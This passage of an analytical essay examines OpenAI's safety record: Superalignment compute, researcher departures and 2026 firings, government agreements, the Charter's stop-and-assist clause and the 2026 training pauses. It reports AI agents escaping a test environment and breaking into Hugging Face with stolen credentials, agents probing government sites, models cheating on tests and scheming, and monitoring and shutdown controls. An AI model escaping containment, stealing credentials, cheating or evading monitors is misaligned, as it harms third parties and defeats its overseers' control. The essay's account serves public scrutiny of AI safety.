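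The best argument for studying the newest models is that they are getting harder to test. When the researchers stated the grader's preference in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user. The researchers doubt that their method will keep working if future models can recognise planted beliefs. A laboratory that studied only old models would find out about such problems late, unless it learned of them from an evaluator with early access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and, according to Højmark and colleagues, detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same test software.

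### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI's most ambitious safety plan assumed the resources of a frontier laboratory. In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI set out to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. A new team under Sutskever and Leike would build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

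Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it had never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. The sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests.

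OpenAI had never told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. One of Kahn's sources gave examples of what the figure could have meant, each implying a different amount for the first year.

| Possible meaning of the pledge | Share due in the first year |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent in each of the four years | 20 per cent |
| 5 per cent in each of the four years | 5 per cent |
| Very little for three years and most of it in the fourth | 1 or 2 per cent |

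The New Yorker's 2026 investigation included an estimate of the compute the team actually received, which Tech Brew summarises as around 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's total, on the oldest hardware. The researchers believe OpenAI kept the better chips for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this.

OpenAI has two possible defences, but neither is very convincing. The estimate happens to match the last row of the table, so OpenAI could argue that it had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team. But a four-year plan that leaves most of the computing to the final year makes little sense for research that has to build on its own results. OpenAI could also argue that it had pledged the compute to the problem and expected many teams to contribute, but it does not appear to have published a total for other teams. It did not respond to Kahn's questions.

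Even 1 or 2 per cent was a lot of compute by the standards of safety research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5.8 billion on compute in 2024, so that share would have cost roughly $60 million to $120 million a year, and somewhat less on old chips. Few university groups could have spent that much. The team used this allocation for its work on weak-to-strong supervision, although one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. Working at a frontier laboratory gave the researchers more compute than they would have had elsewhere, but OpenAI also needed chips for the products and larger models that would keep it at the frontier.

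In reply to Leike's public criticism, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating" its safety work. They put more weight on testing the models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends this emphasis with the same reasoning OpenAI gives for iterative deployment. Such testing depends on frontier models more than theoretical work does. It also ties safety research more closely to the release schedule, which testers were finding too tight by 2025.

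### Who decides what gets built

Several researchers who had access and compute left because they disagreed with how OpenAI was using its position. Leike had joined because he thought it would be "the best place in the world to do this research", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. When he left, he wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

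Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, told Vox he had gradually lost trust in its leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. That August, he described to Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing influence over what was fit to publish. If he is right, OpenAI was limiting the value of research that its frontier position had made possible by discouraging staff from sharing it with outsiders.

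Brundage left in October 2024 on friendlier terms. In a farewell post, he wrote that he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent, and that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready for AGI. Being an insider had become a handicap in his policy work, because people could discount his advice as the company's.

Fortune reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. Some had been fired. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, name Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, but could not establish what the two had allegedly leaked. Both had co-written the weak-to-strong study with Leike and Sutskever, who also left, so at least four of its twelve authors left within about five months of its publication.

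Departing employees also had a reason to keep quiet. Kahn reports that OpenAI had made them sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about that provision, called it embarrassing and promised to change it. He also said OpenAI had never used it to take back anyone's shares.

Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who wanted to focus more on safety, both moved to Anthropic. Their choice suggests that they highly valued access to frontier models. It gives less support to OpenAI's claim that OpenAI itself must lead, because they thought they could make better use of that access at a rival.

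OpenAI reorganised this work again in August 2026, when it dissolved its Preparedness team and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to an automated news summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The change does not necessarily mean OpenAI will do less of this work, but it removes a group whose only job was to look for catastrophic risks.

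### The dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. The researchers said OpenAI had put its corporate interests before safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

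Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident revealed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored and, according to the researchers' letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

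OpenAI has not specified what information the three passed on, so outsiders cannot judge the firings. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work, so both sides could be partly right. But the dispute is about work that only insiders can do. Baker and colleagues had shown that the wrong kind of training teaches models to hide their reasoning. To keep that reasoning readable, companies will have to agree to avoid such training, and Balesni was working on an agreement to do so. If safety staff cannot tell what they can safely share, they will probably share less, and people outside OpenAI will benefit less from its access to its own models.

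### Whether to stay

The day before OpenAI confirmed the dismissals, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) published an open letter in the newsletter Transformer calling on safety-minded researchers to leave all the frontier companies. He argued that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected each company's claim to be the only one that would deploy AI morally. He admitted there are real reasons to stay, chiefly that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

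Leaving would slow the companies only if they could not easily replace the people who left, or if the departures alarmed staff, governments or customers. If the companies hired replacements, they might continue at the same speed with fewer people inside to object. Leike seems to have had this in mind when he resigned. He told the colleagues he left behind that he was counting on them to change OpenAI's culture (quoted in Goldman, 2024).

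People who stay can also speak out. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that important staff who remained there publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. But Coxon, in a passage Bengio quotes, described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among his colleagues, in which people accept the race and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can.

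Bengio's alternative is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. That is a large sum for a safety organisation, but it equals about 0.4 per cent of OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026, so LawZero cannot match the frontier companies' models soon. It may not need to, because it may be able to use models that others release. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that open-weight models speed up safety research and that his own group uses the leading ones. But he also warned that nobody can stop bad actors from removing these models' safety training, and he expects releasing them to become more dangerous.

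How much a researcher would lose by leaving depends on the project. Someone studying weak supervision of strong models can continue with open-weight models. Someone studying how reward-seeking develops during a company's training runs would lose access to the model snapshots, and someone deciding whether to delay a release would no longer make that decision. Bengio's advice is strongest for researchers who could continue their work elsewhere and whose presence mainly reassures others that the company is careful.

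Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in the late summer of 2026 to join METR, which tests frontier models without building them. He wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety.

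## What frontier status has bought with governments and other labs

When Benton left Anthropic for METR, he was in effect acting as if OpenAI were wrong to claim, in the second half of the leadership clause, that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. METR can influence companies only by testing their models, publishing what it finds and persuading people.

Testing OpenAI's claim requires separating access (who gets invited), agenda-setting (whose proposals people discuss) and outcomes (which rules or practices changed). OpenAI has had a great deal of access, but a government can listen to a company without acting on what it says.

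### Who gets invited

OpenAI had access to Congress before it led in any area of AI. Brockman testified at a Senate hearing on AI in November 2016, when the lab was less than a year old. Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI, testified to a House subcommittee in April 2018, just over a week after OpenAI published the Charter.

ChatGPT got OpenAI into more important meetings. On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent company at the White House. Meta was absent, and an official explained that the meeting was for companies then leading the field. This is good evidence that frontier status gets a company invited.

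Twelve days later Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee. The other two witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM, which was not a leading developer of language models, and Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the industry who had no frontier model. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator John Kennedy asked all three which rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Kennedy asked only Altman whether he would be qualified to administer them. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

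### The licensing proposal

Altman answered Kennedy by proposing a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. The agency would also set safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape. Independent experts would check whether each model met the standards.

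Senator Jon Ossoff asked where to draw the line for licensing. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, and the agency could move it as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capability, and suggested covering models that can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He wanted to leave smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers outside the strictest rules. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were meant for the approach to AGI, not for the models of 2023, so his proposal would have put little immediate burden on OpenAI.

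The senators took the idea seriously. Richard Durbin said it was strange to hear companies ask for regulation, and described their message as "stop me before I innovate again". The law firm Pillsbury counted Durbin and three other senators as supporters of a federal AI agency and wrote that their positions echoed Altman's testimony. But Marcus had also called for an agency and for safety reviews before release, and Altman said he wanted to "echo support" for what Marcus had just proposed on international regulation. Altman was not the only source of these ideas, though he probably made them more newsworthy because he was asking for limits on his own company.

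Congress did not create the agency. The closest result was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. It did not require licences. The order used the kind of threshold Altman had mentioned to Ossoff, but other companies and academic researchers were proposing similar ones. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

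By then Altman's position was changing too. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Fortune (2025) called this "worlds away" from his 2023 testimony. A company can also use its influence to weaken rules. But his change of mind doesn't explain why the licensing plan failed, because Congress had already had two years to act on it.

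### What OpenAI promised governments

OpenAI's dealings with governments have produced a series of promises, most of them shared with its competitors.

| Agreement | What the companies undertook | Other signatories | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Test models inside and outside the company before release, protect unreleased weights, report publicly on capabilities and limits, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content | Six companies at first | No |
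| Access for the UK's AI safety institute, from 2023 | Let government experts test models, in some cases before release | Anthropic and Google DeepMind | No |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework by February 2025, with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model that cannot be kept below them | Fifteen companies at first | No |
| Agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, August 2024 | Give the institute access to major new models before and after release | Anthropic, in a separate agreement | Voluntary, with no power to block a release |
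| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Five companies | No |

The 2023 White House commitments committed OpenAI to little at first. Those about particular models covered only models more powerful than the ones already available, which included GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, so OpenAI promised nothing new about the model it was selling.

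The Seoul commitments were stricter on paper, since companies promised that in extreme cases they would not build a model at all. But each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them.

The testing agreements produced the clearest practical result. In 2025 the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. The government's testers needed their own expertise and OpenAI's cooperation to find the flaws, but they didn't need to train a frontier model.

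### The Accord and its deadlines

Trump published the Accord on 29 September 2026. Its signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later government statements. Under the Accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

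The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the resulting deadlines, which the table compares with what Altman proposed in 2023.

| Altman's proposal, May 2023 | The Accord's deadlines |
|---|---|
| An agency that can grant and withdraw licences | No agency. Each company forms an internal safety team by 31 December 2026 and aims to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027 |
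| Safety standards, including tests to pass before release | Each company announces a plan for technical controls by 31 December and has minimum internal standards in place by 31 January |
| Independent experts who check models against those standards | Each company hires an external auditor by 31 December, with no date for finishing an audit |

Of Altman's three proposals, the independent check has survived best, but in a weaker form. He wanted auditors to test models against outside standards, whereas the Accord's auditors will assess whether a company's own controls work and report to a committee of its board. If an audit finds a problem, the committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it, but no regulator can stop the company from releasing the model.

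*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies already had several of the recommended practices in place, and that existing controls sometimes fail. For example, the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in had got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

That incident also makes it harder to credit the Accord to OpenAI's influence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the document as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents. The behavior of OpenAI's models may have contributed as much to the Accord as anything the company told officials.

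The government has not ruled out going further, since the Accord mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Amodei called it only "a start". *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the task force's wording for the December plan, which again focuses on stopping models from entering systems "in unexpected ways". If the auditors find that the controls don't prevent this, the administration will have to decide whether a moral obligation is enough.

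### Practices that spread between laboratories

OpenAI's best claim to having influenced other labs is the system card. Google researchers led by Margaret Mitchell had already proposed model cards, short documents on a model's intended uses and limits, in 2018. OpenAI published a broader system card for its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and a 60-page one for GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic and Google now publish similar documents with their major models. But OpenAI itself released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model.

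OpenAI followed a competitor in adopting a safety framework, which sets out what a company will do if its models become dangerous. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. METR, an outside organisation then called ARC Evals, was helping to develop such policies before Anthropic adopted one, and Anthropic thanked it for its help. Governments spread the practice through the Seoul commitments, and in 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks.

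The best case against the Charter's pessimism about advocacy is that a small organisation without a frontier model helped design a practice that most of the leading developers adopted within about eighteen months. But the organisation needed one of those developers to go first, and Anthropic had a reason to because it wanted others to copy it.

Some kinds of cooperation require a frontier model. In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum to develop safety practices and share information. They limited membership to companies that build frontier models, a rule that excluded advocacy organisations but allowed developers well behind OpenAI to join. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 the members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats, which they might not have shared with an advocacy organisation.

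In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some safeguards for the tests and published the results in August. Neither company needed to lead in capabilities to do this. Outside evaluators could have run many of the same tests with the same permissions, but two competitors can offer each other equal access, which makes it easier for both to agree. The models were already public, so the tests could not delay their release.

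### What outsiders achieved

METR and Apollo Research have influenced individual models as well as general policies. METR's predecessor tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude for the ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI reported the results in GPT-4's system card. In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic published that advice and said it had largely fixed the problem before release.

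Both organisations depended on the companies for early access. A company can refuse it, limit what evaluators publish, or give them too little time. The dismissal of Korbak, who said the company had objected to his communications with METR, shows that access can remain uncertain even after a company invites an evaluator in. METR has more freedom when it tests public models. Its best-known result, published in March 2025, was that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months. METR needed little privileged access for this result, which people in government and industry have discussed ever since.

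The greatest success of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, along with Bengio and hundreds of other researchers and public figures. The New York Times put the industry leaders in its headline, which suggests that their signatures attracted much of the attention. An open letter two months earlier had called on laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. It also shaped public debate for a while, but no leading laboratory agreed to pause.

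The Center's statement proposed no specific rule, which made it easier for executives to sign. Campaigners have since made more specific demands. In October 2026 the Center's newsletter reported the launch of Team Human, a public movement that wants an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The Accord has no provision for slowing AI down.

The International AI Safety Report has influenced governments more quietly, by giving officials a common account of the risks without recommending policies. After the first global AI safety summit in November 2023, governments asked Bengio to lead a review of the evidence on advanced AI, with an advisory panel nominated by about 30 countries. His group of roughly 100 experts published the first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Bengio didn't need a frontier model to lead the review, but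 the experts relied partly on what the companies had chosen to publish.

California's SB 53 shows most clearly what people without frontier models can achieve, because it is a law. Scott Wiener, a state senator, wrote it with support from advocacy groups, after the governor had vetoed his stricter bill in 2024. The governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. It requires large frontier developers to:

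- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it;
- tell the state about serious safety incidents;
- refrain from punishing staff who report catastrophic risks.

The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. That is a small sum for OpenAI, but the five agreements in the earlier table carry no fines.

The first two duties in Wiener's bill closely follow safety frameworks and system cards, which companies had already tried voluntarily. This made it harder to argue that the duties were impractical. Before the bill passed, Anthropic endorsed it but OpenAI did not. Having a frontier laboratory's support may have helped.

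### What OpenAI added

Anthropic is the most useful comparison for estimating how much influence OpenAI would have without the lead. In 2023 Anthropic had far fewer users and much less money, yet its chief executive attended the same White House meeting in May, and it signed the same commitments in July. It reached a testing agreement with the American institute on the same day as OpenAI and also signed the Accord. The White House left Meta out of the May meeting, but Meta signed both the July commitments and the Accord. Nvidia signed the Accord too, though its power comes mainly from selling chips. Most of OpenAI's access therefore looks like what any large AI company gets, whether or not its model is the best.

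ChatGPT is the main exception. It made AI an urgent subject for politicians and made Altman a much more important witness. But this influence came from a popular product, not from OpenAI's best model. Anthropic already had a chatbot and Google had the technology to release one, so without ChatGPT, another company would probably have drawn the same attention before long, and governments would have begun to act somewhat later.

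OpenAI also trained people who went on to influence the industry from elsewhere. Former employees founded Anthropic, which published the first safety framework, and METR, which helped with that framework. Some of their expertise came from working with OpenAI's models. But this is odd support for the leadership clause, because these people had their effect after leaving, and many would have worked on AI safety anyway.

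The Charter's claim about advocacy is partly right, because almost every success by outsiders needed some cooperation from a company that builds frontier models. That doesn't mean the company had to be OpenAI, although Anthropic did not yet exist when the Charter was published in 2018. When there are several leading labs, an evaluator refused by one can ask another, and governments can hold a reluctant company to what its competitors already do. If Google had been the only frontier lab, its refusal could have left METR with no frontier model to test.

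## The commitments meant to limit racing

Governments have mostly asked OpenAI for promises that its competitors made too. OpenAI had made a far more demanding promise on its own in 2018, in the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, which appears directly above the leadership clause.

The clause was supposed to remove a danger that arises when several laboratories all try to stay in the lead. Suppose a careful laboratory has nearly built AGI and wants another six months for tests. If OpenAI is close behind and won't stop, that laboratory has to choose between finishing its tests and being the first to build AGI. If it knows that OpenAI will stop competing and help, it can take the six months. But it has to believe the promise well before AGI is finished, so the vaguer the terms are, the less extra time it will have for testing.

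### The clause term by term

OpenAI promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" but did not explain how it would recognise one. "Value-aligned" could mean that the project wants AGI to benefit everyone or, much more strictly, that it agrees with OpenAI about how to achieve this. "Safety-conscious" describes an attitude, so a project could qualify with unproven safety methods. The promise did not cover careless rivals, so OpenAI could keep racing them until AGI was built.

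The project must also come "close to building AGI before we do", so it must be both near AGI and ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI explained "close" only by giving an example of a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It did not specify who would estimate the chance or what would count as success.

The meaning of "success" matters most when the race is close. Suppose four equally good laboratories, one of them OpenAI, are certain to produce AGI between them within two years. If success means being first, each has a 25 per cent chance, and none reaches the better-than-even trigger. Even two laboratories would fall short, with exactly 50 per cent each. If success means building AGI at all in that time, all four might reach the trigger, but none would be ahead of OpenAI. Either way, the clause applies only when another careful project is clearly in front, which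 becomes less likely the better OpenAI follows the leadership clause.

OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", so it would have to negotiate with the other project, perhaps while both were still racing. It didn't name anyone to decide when it should stop competing and start assisting. That decision would have fallen to the nonprofit's board in 2018 and would presumably fall to the corporation's directors now. The Charter gives neither the rival nor any outsider a way to start the process.

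Assistance could mean as little as sharing safety research. Tech Brew describes the strongest version, in which OpenAI donates its resources to the rival. "Stop competing" is just as vague, since OpenAI could stop training larger models but keep selling ChatGPT. In 2018 it had no products and could have closed fairly cheaply. It now has shareholders, customers and long contracts for computing, and its suppliers would still expect payment even if another company was about to fulfil the mission.

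### Microsoft's veto

Farrow and Marantz reported in their April 2026 New Yorker investigation that OpenAI's first large investor gained a way to block the strongest version of the clause about a year after the company published the Charter. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*, an issue of his AI newsletter.

In the spring of 2019 OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Amodei led the safety team and had argued for the clause while drafting the Charter. He had also helped pitch the deal to Bill Gates. Many people on his team feared that Microsoft would add terms that overrode OpenAI's ethical commitments. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, and Altman agreed to the first, which was to preserve the clause. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. He recalled that "eighty per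 cent of the charter was just betrayed."

According to the New Yorker, when Amodei confronted Altman about the provision, Altman denied that it existed. Amodei read it aloud, then made another colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

The story draws on the notes of Amodei, who is now a rival, and the competing accounts of who denied what rely on memory. The evidence for the provision is stronger, because it was a term in a contract and Altman did not dispute it in his reported answer. Amodei's figure of 80 per cent seems too high as a reading of the text, since a merger veto would not have stopped OpenAI from ending its own training runs or giving away its safety research. But OpenAI had publicly repeated in March 2019 that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation, and three months later it was about to give one investor the power to block such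 a merger.

### Whether a rival triggered it in 2026

In June 2025, Altman wrote on his blog, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Farrow and Marantz suggest that this was arguably the moment when the Charter called for OpenAI to stop competing. The obvious candidate for OpenAI's help is Anthropic, which Amodei now runs.

Amodei's forecasts strengthen the argument. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without people. Kahn (2026) reviews the essay in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. In the podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei estimated that "a country of geniuses in a data center" was just a few years away.

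The table sets out how the argument fares against each term.

| Term | Evidence that Anthropic qualifies | How OpenAI could dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| Value-aligned | It is a public benefit corporation that aims to reduce AI's risks across the industry | Altman objects to one laboratory controlling the technology and handing out its benefits |
| Safety-conscious | It has delayed a model and let in outside evaluators | It is racing too, and has disclosed safety incidents of its own |
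| Close to AGI | Amodei expects enormously capable systems within a few years | Current models still fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index |
| Before OpenAI | Its best public model ranked first on a leading index in December | OpenAI ranked second, and neither company's private models are public |
| Better than even within two years | Amodei's shorter forecast falls inside that period | He wrote "may", about a different milestone, and gave no odds for AGI |
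| Case-by-case agreement | OpenAI could propose one at any time | Until both companies sign one, OpenAI has no specific duty to carry out |

OpenAI's best defence is that Anthropic is not clearly ahead. It could even claim to have reached AGI first, since it launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", but it would then have to explain how Astra meets the Charter's definition. Amodei's forecasts are weaker evidence than they look, because a chief executive who needs investors has reasons to predict fast progress. To act on them, OpenAI would also have to accept a competitor's estimate of the competitor's own chances, which few companies would do.

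OpenAI has probably not broken the clause as written. But the clause was meant to prevent a late race with too little time for safety, and several closely matched companies are now in something very like that. The clause doesn't cover them because none is far enough ahead.

OpenAI does not appear to be preparing to leave the last stage of AGI development to someone else. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, repeated the company's goal of building an automated AI researcher. In November, OpenAI wrote that commercial competition "drives progress", a view that fits poorly with a promise to stop competing.

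### Waiting for solutions instead of a rival

The closest thing to a replacement is in the April 2026 principles, where Altman says he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to sufficiently solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems "before proceeding further with our work".

This principle improves on the 2018 clause because OpenAI would wait when a problem was unsolved, whoever was ahead. It could therefore apply in a tight race or to a company with no rivals. But Altman stated it as an expectation, which is weaker than the commitment in the Charter. OpenAI would presumably judge for itself when it had solved a problem "sufficiently", and it would stay at the front afterwards.

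OpenAI would also be waiting for other companies, whereas the 2018 clause needed only OpenAI and one recipient willing to accept its help. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories at a staff meeting in September 2026, though agreement might be hard to reach. The following month, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI called for collective action among the laboratories, together with government measures to change their incentives, and promised concrete proposals later.

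### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has more precise rules for holding back a dangerous model. Its *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025 version) covers risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It sets two thresholds in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | It enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the work without people |
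| Cybersecurity | It removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-protected targets | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets |
| AI self-improvement | It is worth as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | It fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months |

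OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High capability. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Until it has specified the safeguards for Critical, its policy is to "halt further development". An automated researcher that met OpenAI's own main goal could therefore reach the level at which the company must halt development.

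An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to use. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI also sets the standard for ending the halt, which lasts until the company specifies safeguards that it considers good enough.

The 2025 version added a provision about competitors under the heading "Marginal risk". If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

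There is a sensible argument for this provision, since OpenAI protects few people by withholding dangerous help that anyone can already get from another company's model. If two companies both followed the rule, neither could let its safeguards fall below the other's, so they could not drag each other all the way down. But a third company without such a rule could still pull both towards its own level. The provision also reverses the logic of the Charter, because it can make a careless rival a reason for OpenAI to relax its safeguards, whereas the Charter made a careful rival a reason to stop competing.

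### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's rules faced their first serious test in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face and the company found that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. Since then, OpenAI has slowed down at least twice and Anthropic has done so once.

| Company | What it stopped | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 18 August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run still on hold | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities |
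| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until 1 October | A model in training gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment, with no incident |

The August slowdown was partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that some Astra training continued under stricter security while a significant number of other tasks stayed paused. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to the new, more secure systems. It reported great cost and delay to its frontier research, and estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored work.

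On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed a Critical rating for Astra, its first model to receive one. It launched Astra two days later, 27 days after first saying it could not rule out that rating. OpenAI had followed its framework if the safeguards it specified in those weeks were adequate, but the company itself judged whether they were. By then it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

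OpenAI's second training pause became public in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) links it to the disclosure, hours earlier, that OpenAI's agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. OpenAI later said the pause began on 20 September and tied it to a different incident, so training may have stopped several days before the pause became public. The company said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

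日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says OpenAI's monitors noticed the model's behaviour within 15 minutes of the incident's start and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority, they missed that limit by a wide margin.

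In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out controls for three stages:

- **Research.** OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access and uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers.
- **Internal use.** Staff use a model for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, company messages and source code. OpenAI monitors everything the model does.
- **Public release.** OpenAI adds more tests, by outsiders too for its most capable models, and looks for misuse afterwards.

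A model must pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers didn't build a stop function into their own programs. This cutoff would have saved little time in September if, as seems likely, most of the two and a half hours was spent deciding what to do.

OpenAI proposed going further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause. It argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. For now, OpenAI treats a full safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as an aspiration.

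### What a six-week delay achieves

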